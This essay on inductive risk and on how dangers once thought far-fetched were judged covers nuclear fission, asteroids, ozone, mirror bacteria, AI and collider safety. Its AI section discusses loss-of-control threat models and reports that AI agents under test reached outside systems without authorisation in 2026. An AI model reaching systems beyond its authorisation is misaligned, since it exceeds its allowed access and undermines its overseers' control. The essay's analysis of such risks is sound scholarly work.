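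In her 2007 chapter *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas bases this conclusion on a duty that everyone has. Her examples of how people fulfil it are the emergency room, which tolerates false positives, and the criminal court, which tolerates false negatives. The law also punishes reckless drivers, even if they meant no harm. Douglas sees only two ways in which scientists could be exempt from this duty. One is that the search for knowledge outranks every other good, but societies restrict experiments on human beings and cancel expensive research projects, so they evidently don't think it does.

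The other is that someone else could take over the duty. An overseer would have to follow the research at every stage and have authority to overrule technical choices. Often only the researchers know where a mistake might lie. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the probability was infinitesimal. Douglas points out that few people outside Los Alamos could even have thought of the question.

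This is a good argument that scientists have a duty to think about error, but it doesn't settle how they should fulfil that duty. A doctor has to admit the patient or send them home, and a jury has to return a verdict, but researchers can often just describe their uncertainty.

### Hedged findings and other people's values

Stamenkovic (2024) describes a clear shift among philosophers of science towards giving moral and political values more influence over every phase of research. Betz (2013) is among those who resist it, arguing in *In defence of the value free ideal* that such values should play no part in justifying findings. He argues on democratic grounds that elected institutions should set a society's goals, and that they can't do so properly if a handful of experts have already built their own goals into the facts.

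Betz argues that scientists can hedge instead of choosing between plain statements such as "dioxins cause cancer" and "dioxins do not". He accepts that Douglas's argument would be very strong if they had to choose. The toxicologists could report the whole range of tumour counts, do the calculation with and without a safe threshold, and show how the result changes with the significance level. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge. At one extreme the authors can only say that they understand a process poorly, and at the other they can give a full probability distribution. IPCC authors interviewed for Gundersen's *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant* also endorsed value-free science as an ideal to aim at.

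In a 2009 book that Betz quotes, Douglas replied that a scientist who states an uncertainty must still decide whether the statement is accurate enough, and that this is a moral judgment. Rudner's objection to Jeffrey was the same. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Scientists who have tried and failed to rule out a possibility can say so without weighing the consequences of error.

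This does show that scientists can make some policy-relevant statements without taking a significant inductive risk. But the safest statements may be of little use. Almost any far-fetched scenario is consistent with what we know, so saying this about each of 1,000 scenarios would do very little to help a government choose which to study. Researchers also can't always tell how much to hedge. Epidemiologists often take the cause of death from death certificates, which are especially unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer. Douglas notes that nobody knows the error rate well, so researchers can't simply carry it through their calculations. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify and report every uncertainty, but thinks they should get as close to the ideal as they can.

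Another worry is that readers can't use results that reflect a scientist's values if their own values differ. Suppose a pathologist worried about public health classes every doubtful growth as cancer. A toxicologist then picks the more alarming dose model for the same reason, and a regulator adds a large safety margin without knowing that the other two have already been cautious. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they could produce a far stricter limit than any of the three would have chosen. Douglas wants scientists to state their value judgments openly. That would help, but to undo the pathologist's caution, the regulator would also need a record of which growths were doubtful, which is the kind of detail Betz wants scientists to report anyway.

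Letting the stakes affect what scientists accept also risks wishful or fearful reasoning. Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a claim needs, but never to count as evidence for it. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to enforce. A pathologist who classes a doubtful growth as harmless because of the cost of overregulation records the same diagnosis as one who wants the chemical cleared. The paper industry requested the 1990 review of the slides, and Maine then relaxed its water standards. The reviewers may have been right, but nobody can tell from the tumour counts alone which kind of reasoning produced them. Researchers who have built a career on warning about a danger may be tempted in the opposite direction.

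It seems best for scientists to hedge as far as they usefully can and to state the value judgments they can't avoid, but this is disputed. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

### Accepting a danger and pursuing it

Philosophers of science have their own version of the distinction between belief and attention that reconciled Sagan's maxim with Price's principle. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two contexts in which scientists appraise theories. In the context of acceptance, they ask whether to accept a theory, and in the context of pursuit, they ask whether it is worth working on. *Rationally warranted promise*, a paper about which ideas deserve pursuit, builds on this distinction. It lists several tests of promise, including Laudan's own, which was the rate at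 which an idea solves scientific problems.

That test doesn't suit far-fetched dangers, because a catastrophe that has never happened may not explain anything scientists are puzzled by. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer give a broader account in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, where pursuing something is rational if it serves a given set of goals, which may be practical. If the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, a study can be worth doing even if it adds nothing to scientific theory.

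Jeffrey gives an example of this in the paper where he denies that scientists should accept hypotheses. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno doubts that inquiry can ever lead to knowledge, and Socrates replies that people will be better off if they try. Jeffrey treats this as a bet, assigns knowledge a value of 1,000 "for amusement", and calculates that inquiry is rational even if its chance of success is only 0.001. He adds that this kind of faith in inquiry commits a person to a course of action but doesn't require accepting that the underlying thesis is true.

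A reason to pursue a hypothesis can be different from a weak reason to accept it, a question that Nyrup takes up in a doctoral thesis on the decision theory of pursuit. Suppose one danger has a 5% chance of being real but nobody can think of a way to investigate it, while another has a 0.1% chance and a $2 million study would show whether it is real. There is more reason to study the second danger, even though there is more reason to believe in the first.

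At a workshop on cold fusion in October 1989, the physicist Edward Teller treated accepting a claim and pursuing it as separate questions. He called the subject a "very unclear and low probability road", but argued for continuing the research because a positive result would be so novel (Messinger, Metzler and Price 2026, *Gatekeeping*).

The case for a wide net requires only a judgment about what to study. Its supporters ask researchers to examine many scenarios that are probably unreal, which researchers can do without accepting any of them. Both sides of the debate about inductive risk agree that values may influence the choice of what to study. The critics Rudner was answering conceded this and objected only that choosing problems isn't part of scientific method. Douglas calls the point widely acknowledged, and Betz says that science remains value-free when values merely determine the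 research question. If Jeffrey is right, scientists can give a funder a rough probability and let the funder decide whether a study is worth the money. So even if Jeffrey and Betz are right about acceptance, the case for a wide net is unaffected.

Price and his colleagues rely on a more controversial argument than they need. Messinger and colleagues use Douglas's principle to extend Price's low bar to deciding whether to keep a body of claims under discussion. (They acknowledge that some of them work in the field they are defending.) But keeping a claim under discussion is a form of pursuit, so they could have reached the same conclusion without discussing acceptance.

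Inductive risk matters more when someone publicly rejects a danger. A funder who turns down a proposal may have better uses for the money, but someone who tells the public that a danger is imaginary has taken a position on whether it exists. Price and Connelly accuse *Nature* of doing this carelessly when it dismissed fears about AI as "fearmongering narratives", because its editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger. This criticism depends on something like Douglas's duty to consider the consequences of error. The same criticism would apply to a scientist who announced on weak evidence that the danger was real, because a false alarm also has consequences.

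Choosing projects by the stakes also raises a version of Betz's democratic worry, because a few researchers or donors may decide which catastrophes get attention. But other people can see a list of funded projects and object to it, which is much harder to do with a pathologist's decision about a doubtful slide.

Once a study is under way, its researchers face the same choices as the toxicologists. If they fear the danger and count every ambiguous result as a sign of it, they will raise more false alarms. It would be safer to report those results as ambiguous and show how the conclusion changes if they are counted differently, so that a second team knows what to check.

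## Which dangers were once thought far-fetched?

The case for a wide net depends on some real dangers looking far-fetched while there is still time to act. Asteroid impacts are the clearest example, since people kept laughing about them long after there was good evidence. Nuclear weapons, ozone depletion, mirror bacteria and AI fit the claim less well, because some of the doubters had good reasons, some of the dangers had hardly occurred to anyone, and nobody yet knows whether mirror bacteria or AI could cause a global catastrophe. A list of famous warnings can show how people received them and what changed their minds, but not how often such warnings are right.

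### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". The Ashburton Guardian, a New Zealand newspaper, reported the remark within two days in *Splitting the Atom* (1933).

Rutherford was talking about one particular method, splitting atoms by firing protons at them with a machine that two physicists in his laboratory had built. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but so few hit that the process used far more energy than it produced. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, calls the remark perfectly reasonable in this context.

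Rutherford may not have believed that nuclear energy would always be out of reach. Backreaction quotes the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release it and deliberately played down the possibility to postpone a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would unlock this energy before they had learned to live in peace. Jenkin is inferring a motive, which is hard to prove. But if he is right, this well-known dismissal of a real danger was an attempt to delay it, and what experts say in public can be a poor guide to what they think.

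Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. In his posthumous *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls realizing as he crossed Southampton Row that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could split another atom, and a large enough lump would sustain the reaction. Szilard knew what this might lead to because he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities.

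Szilard found no enthusiasm among physicists for his idea of a chain reaction. Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which was the only way to keep it secret. He also wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements, at a cost of about £2,000. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed.

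Szilard's doubters had a good case. In Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out that Szilard's patent depended on a kind of reaction that nobody knew existed. Szilard had no experimental support for it, and he mixed the good idea with several bad ones. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the scheme would work.

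That was a reason not to believe Szilard, but £2,000 would have been a small price for a first look. He might still have found nothing. Enrico Fermi had already bombarded uranium with neutrons by 1935, and almost no one, including Fermi, realised that the atoms were splitting. And if Szilard had succeeded, Germany might have learned about fission several years before the war, so an earlier discovery might not have made the world safer.

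By December 1938 Szilard had given up, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium. Fermi, by then in New York, had also thought of a chain reaction, but when a colleague, Isidor Rabi, passed on Szilard's plea for secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said there was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard recalls that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

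Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor to rent a gram of radium and test whether uranium gave off the neutrons. On 3 March 1939, after a single afternoon's work at Columbia University, he and Walter Zinn saw that it did. Szilard later said he had little doubt that night that the world was "headed for grief", according to a US government history published by OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office.

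Szilard's years of forethought achieved less than popular accounts suggest. He persuaded several physicists to withhold their results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France published his. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, summarises its study of Szilard in *New report* (2015). It says Joliot-Curie's publication led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes. MIRI thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The letter that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 reached President Roosevelt, who set up a committee. But Wellerstein traces the American bomb programme to a British report of 1941, and he thinks Szilard's main achievement was to get physicists used to secrecy.

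Drawing general rules from this one story would be risky. In a history of the bomb's development, Ord (2022) warns that the same process might turn out differently a second time, so researchers can use the history to identify possible dangers and strategies, but not to predict how events will unfold.

### Asteroid impacts

Astronomers understood the basic danger from asteroids decades before governments did anything about it. In 1941 Fletcher Watson estimated how often asteroids hit the Earth, using the first three that astronomers had seen come close. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported an unusually large amount of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 km across had caused the extinction. Many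 palaeontologists resisted the idea, and geologists did not identify a crater of the right age, in Mexico, until 1991.

Even once people accepted that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, it was hard to get money to look for the next one. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth-object programme, recalls in a passage quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) that people would at first laugh and ask when the last impact was. Astronomers called this the "giggle factor", and a 1994 text reprinted by the blog Cosmic Tusk warned that anyone asking governments for substantial funding would have to overcome it. The text also noted that objects a few metres across often explode in the air with more energy than the Hiroshima bomb, mostly over oceans or thinly populated land, where nobody reports them.

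A few politicians took the asteroid hazard seriously before there was anything to see. Congress asked NASA to study it, and in 1992 a group of scientists proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a telescope search for the largest objects. Congressman George Brown opened a hearing on the subject in March 1993 with remarks that David Morrison, the astronomer who chaired the group, has republished. Brown said he knew newcomers tended to be sceptical, and admitted that no asteroid had ever killed any of his colleagues' friends, relatives or constituents.

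In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. According to Newsweek (2014), this was the first major impact people had ever observed, and one of the collisions made a five-mile fireball hotter than the sun. Brown's committee then challenged NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects wider than 1 km within ten years. The impacts got the attention of Congress, and scientists already had a plan that Congress could fund. Without the work of the previous few years, the same event might have led to little more than alarming headlines.

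The Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported in 2000 that the survey was years behind schedule, largely because NASA was spending only $2 million a year on it. Still, a scientist who had presented the original plan to Congress returned in 2002 to testify that astronomers had found more than half of the large objects (SpaceRef, 2002). He said this had cut the risk of an unforeseen catastrophic impact by more than a factor of two. The survey reduced the risk without moving any asteroids, because each large object found to be on a safe path was one less possible threat.

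By late 2025 astronomers had catalogued more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids. NASA's estimates imply that they had found over 95% of those wider than 1 km, but a little under half of those wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region.

Preparation now goes beyond searching for asteroids. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Dimorphos had taken just under 12 hours to complete an orbit, and the collision shortened that by about half an hour, well above NASA's minimum target of 73 seconds.

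The early-warning system had a real test in 2025. In late December 2024, telescopes had detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres wide. Its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a formal notice, and peaked at about 3% in February 2025. Within a week or so, more observations had brought the chance down almost to zero. Astronomers had studied the asteroid further without anyone building a spacecraft or evacuating a city, which is how separate thresholds for study and action are supposed to work.

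Asteroids support the claim that people laugh at real dangers, but their danger is easier to assess than that of the technologies the Cambridge founders had in mind. Craters on the Earth and the Moon give a rough rate of impacts, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead. A sceptical politician could have checked this evidence in the 1980s, but there is no comparable record for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

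### The ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland realised that this was also the problem. With nothing to break them down lower in the atmosphere, the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine atoms. Two reactions would follow:

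Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom destroys a molecule of ozone in one reaction, and a second reaction frees the atom to destroy another. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

The theory that CFCs from spray cans could damage the ozone layer sounded odd, and the chairman of DuPont, the largest manufacturer, reportedly compared it to science fiction. Most of the ridicule came from people with a commercial interest, while many scientists took the theory seriously from the start. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported it in 1976, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans. This costly measure came within four years of the warning, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone that they could blame on CFCs.

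As chemists improved their models, the Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. A reasonable person following the subject might then have concluded that the alarm had been exaggerated.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. None of the models had predicted anything like it. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors because they were below the cutoff programmers had set for believable readings. NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

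Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later strengthened it into a phase-out. When they signed, scientists were still gathering the evidence that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. The 1974 theory had saved a lot of time, because researchers already suspected CFCs when they saw the hole, and diplomats had just negotiated a general convention on the ozone layer that they could add the new limits to.

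The early work probably prevented enormous damage. In a 2009 simulation, Paul Newman and other atmospheric scientists estimated that if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. According to the 2022 international scientific assessment, the Antarctic ozone layer should instead return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

### Mirror bacteria

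Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things on Earth almost always use the same one, building their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. No such organism exists, but some biologists wanted to build one. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, the US National Science Foundation gave two university teams nearly $4 million in 2019 for research towards mirror cells. One stated aim was to "safely deploy" the cells.

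In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says that several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but changed their minds after analysing the risks themselves.

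The scientists argued that because biological molecules recognise each other by shape, immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it, and most antibiotics would have little effect on it. It would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. But they could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

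Hardly anyone had ridiculed the danger of mirror life, because hardly anyone had thought about it. The Ukrainian site Focus.ua, in *"Дзеркальне життя" — дуже погана ідея*, dates the first warnings to 1992. If that is right, the warnings had so little effect that a public funder was paying for the research 27 years later. Real dangers may be overlooked more often than they are ridiculed, and a wide net would need to catch both kinds.

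Experts and governments responded quickly to the warning. John Glass, a leading synthetic biologist, said in 2025 that almost everyone agreed mirror life was a very bad idea, according to Focus.ua. In March 2026 the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high". UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a worldwide moratorium, and in July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, recommend starting work on treaties and laws now because they take a long time. There is no binding global ban, and many of the new restrictions do not cover privately funded researchers.

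There is still dissent, mostly about how certain the danger is and how far restrictions should go. The Russian-language site KZ24, in *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, cites British government science advisers as saying that a mirror structure might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but could also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The scientists' own report extrapolates from known biology, and nobody could fully confirm it without making the organism. Some public statements have gone further than the evidence. Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) quotes both the *Science* paper, which says mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many immune defences, and a biologist who said they would cause lethal infections and spread "without check". Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, write more cautiously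 that "some scientists warn" of a threat that mirror bacteria "could" pose.

Banning mirror bacteria would do very little harm even if the danger turned out to be imaginary, because they have few uses that mirror molecules don't already offer. Restricting the molecules could do more harm, since they last longer in the body than ordinary ones, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on them. Scientists who met in Singapore in September 2026 had still not agreed how far short of a living cell research should stop. If they set the limit too early, a false alarm could deprive patients of useful drugs, and the case for acting on a small probability would be much weaker.

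### Catastrophic risk from AI

Worries about machines that escape human control are as old as the field of AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. For decades few researchers worked on the problem. By May 2023, however, some of the field's best-known scientists had signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

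A few weeks later *Nature* published the editorial that provoked Price. In the headline, the editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They objected mainly that such talk drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that it suited technology companies, because a story about all-powerful machines attracts investment and weakens arguments for regulation.

Price replied that governments will have to deal with both kinds of risk, and that early decisions about a technology can limit later options. He claimed only that the editors had no grounds for ruling the danger out, not that it was real. He also acknowledged that major figures are on both sides, and that the comparison with Challenger was imperfect, partly because nobody was about to launch a human-level AI.

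Price is right that we can't tell from the companies' motives whether a danger exists, because a manufacturer can profit from a true warning. But his slogan doesn't address the complaint about attention. Someone could agree that the risk deserves study and still think it took up too much of the public debate in 2023.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a magazine essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers accept that some research on the subject is worthwhile, but deny that it should be a global priority. They say that one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. When they wrote, AI was doing none of these, and it depended on people for its power stations, chips and cables. They argue that a superintelligent machine would have reason to keep people alive until robots could run the whole supply chain, from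 mines to data centres. Building such an economy would take a long time, and each major step would give people a chance to see the danger coming and intervene.

They also compare the argument for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the claim that it is rational to believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero will seem to justify any sacrifice. They point out that few AI researchers want to outlaw AI chips, so few really accept this reasoning. Their other example is asteroids, on which the world spends relatively little money because an impact is improbable. But the asteroid survey was a way to take an improbable danger seriously at a modest cost, which fits the case for a wide net rather well.

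The argument about checkpoints is the more important one, because it challenges the claim that real dangers can go unrecognised until it is too late. If people will reliably notice a danger from AI as it approaches, there is less need to study it early. Supporters of a wide net can reply that a checkpoint only helps if someone knows what to look for and has the authority to call a halt. Software can also improve much faster than factories, and an AI system that could persuade or pay people to work for it wouldn't need robots for everything. Richards and colleagues anticipate the point about persuasion and answer that the best defence is to tackle the manipulation and fraud that AI makes possible today.

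By October 2026 many leading researchers and companies treated catastrophic risk from AI as serious, though expert forecasts still diverged widely. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real outside systems without authorisation. Such incidents bear on whether developers can keep control of what they build, but they don't establish a risk of extinction, since breaking into a company's computers is very different from being able to kill everyone. A sceptic can say that these incidents are when people notice a problem and respond, while someone more worried can answer that the agents reached outside systems before anyone stopped them.

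### What changed people's minds

In these five cases, opinion changed in response to an explanation of how the harm would happen, a measurement or a visible event, and different audiences responded to different ones.

| Danger | Mechanism | Measurement | Visible event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Chain reaction, 1933: persuaded almost nobody | Neutrons from uranium, 1939: persuaded physicists | None needed before the bomb programmes began |
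| Asteroid impact | Understood by the 1940s: little response | Iridium layer, 1980: persuaded many scientists | Comet hits Jupiter, 1994: persuaded Congress |
| Ozone depletion | Chlorine reactions, 1974: persuaded many scientists and led to the US spray-can ban | Antarctic ozone hole, 1985: helped to bring about the treaty | None |
| Mirror bacteria | Failure of immune recognition, 2024: persuaded many biologists and some governments | None on a living mirror cell | None |
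| AI catastrophe | Loss of control, discussed since at least the 1960s: experts still divided | Tests of AI systems: experts disagree about what they imply | Breaches by agents under test, 2026: evidence about control, not extinction |

A mechanism was enough to persuade scientists when they already knew its steps. Chemists could check the chlorine reactions in a laboratory, and biologists knew how much immune systems depend on the shapes of molecules. Szilard had outlined a mechanism, but the crucial step was missing until Hahn split uranium. The argument for an AI catastrophe also has steps that nobody can check yet, such as claims about what a machine much more capable than its makers would try to do.

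Measurements persuaded more people, but someone needed a reason to make them. Szilard and Zinn knew which neutrons to look for. The British team in Antarctica had been recording ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone worried that spray cans might damage it. The discovery of the hole therefore owed as much to routine monitoring as to any search for dangers.

Waiting for a visible event is the riskiest course. Congress was lucky that the comet hit another planet. An engineered organism or an AI system might not cause a small disaster before a large one, and if it does, people may disagree about what the small one means. The breaches of 2026 look like early signs of a catastrophe to some experts and like serious but ordinary security failures to others.

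## How can a far-fetched danger be ruled out?

Researchers can rule out a far-fetched danger by showing that one of its steps can't happen, or that nature has already created the same conditions many times without a disaster. Past failures to cause the disaster aren't enough. In 1940, J. Harrington's *Scientific American* article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen" assured readers that experiments on uranium would not blow up New York. French physicists had started a chain reaction that soon died out because the neutrons it released moved too fast to split many more atoms. They warned that this result might apply only to their own apparatus, a large mass of uranium under water, but most scientists thought it probably applied in general.

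Within five years engineers had got round the problem by slowing the neutrons down to make a reactor, and by making bombs from material that fast neutrons can split. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, discusses the article in a blog post, *Don't Worry*. He argues that evidence from familiar conditions is a poor guide to safety if someone can change the conditions and the result doesn't extend smoothly to the new ones. Harrington had presented an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, a mistake that also comes up in the dispute over cold fusion.

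### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might fuse nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, and release enough heat to fuse more of it, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret. In Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they also worried about the hydrogen in the oceans.

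A fire spreads only if it heats its surroundings faster than it loses heat. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they all carry a positive charge, so they fuse only at very high temperatures, when they collide fast enough. The fragments produced by fusion then share their energy with nearby nuclei and, more slowly, with electrons. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry the energy away because air is transparent to them. To know whether the atmosphere could burn, the physicists had to find out whether fusion could ever supply energy faster than the X-rays removed it.

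Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did a first calculation in 1942 and found ignition of the atmosphere "just incredibly unlikely". He told Horgan this in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, and said that Emil Konopinski later did much better calculations at Los Alamos. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, physicists therefore could not strictly call ignition impossible when they tested the first bomb, Trinity, in July 1945.

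Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument the following year in a secret report, LA-602. Where they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, that each fusion would release the most energy it could, 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and that all of this energy would heat the air. Even so, they found that at every temperature the air would lose energy faster than it gained it.

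The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It shrank as the air got hotter, and was only about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, according to a passage quoted by Wiescher in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. But 10 MeV is about 100 billion degrees, and the bombs heated the air to a few million. By their report's figures, heating a large enough ball of air to 10 MeV would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, even if all the energy went into that air. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms. They added that in a very large fireball the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would raise the safety factor above 1.6.

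However, they wrote that their argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiment, and that further work was highly desirable. They left open a remote possibility that the air might burn in a more complicated way than the one they had analysed. They also thought that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through its shock and radioactive debris.

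Other scientists did the further work when hydrogen bombs made much larger explosions possible. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who used it, said that nobody told them directly why the numbers mattered. Fusion turned out to be less likely than assumed in LA-602, so the real safety margin was even wider. *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, later published in *Physical Review A*, works backwards, examining what would have to be true for a nuclear detonation to spread through an atmosphere without limit. Sandberg recommends this approach because it can rule out a whole group of scenarios at once.

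Bethe (2020), in an article republished after his death, gives a simpler argument based on stars. The material around an exploding atomic bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, which is at about 20 million degrees. Nuclear reactions around the bomb must therefore be rarer than in stars, which take billions of years to burn their fuel. This argument has far fewer steps than LA-602, so there are fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

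The public heard a less reassuring version in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million would have meant an expected loss of some 7,000 lives. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived her figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Lawrence Livermore Laboratory was asked to check and reached the same conclusion, even for bombs of unrealistically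 high yield.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Particle colliders raised similar fears half a century later. The two best known are the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Each accelerates two beams of particles to almost the speed of light and smashes them together.

One fear concerned strange matter. Atomic nuclei consist of two types of quark, and strange matter would contain a third as well. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a small, negatively charged lump of it produced in a collider could convert every nucleus it met into strange matter, until the whole Earth had been converted. The other fear was that a collider might make a microscopic black hole, which would sink into the Earth and swallow it.

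The standard reply is the cosmic-ray argument. Particles from space hit the Earth and the Moon all the time, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions made anything that could destroy a planet, the Moon would have been destroyed long ago. Piet Hut and Martin Rees, later one of CSER's founders, first used this argument in 1983 against a third fear, that a collision might make empty space itself decay into a different state.

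But a cosmic ray hits a stationary atom, so the products keep moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through the Earth or the Moon. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel, so the products can be slow enough to stay. The Moon's survival is therefore little evidence that slow products are safe.

In 1999, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a colleague tried to rule out the danger from strange matter by looking at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. The galaxy's magnetic fields would slow down any lumps of strange matter that these collisions made, and new stars would absorb them as they formed. Dangerous lumps would make those stars explode, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often this can happen. They concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

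In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent found mistakes in how different versions of this paper stated the risk, and in Brookhaven's own safety report. *Probing the Improbable* says these may have been typesetting errors, but treats them as proof that published risk estimates can be wrong. The bound is also less reassuring than it looks, because with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a risk of 2 in a billion would mean 13 expected deaths a year. The true risk may be zero, but an upper bound alone couldn't show that.

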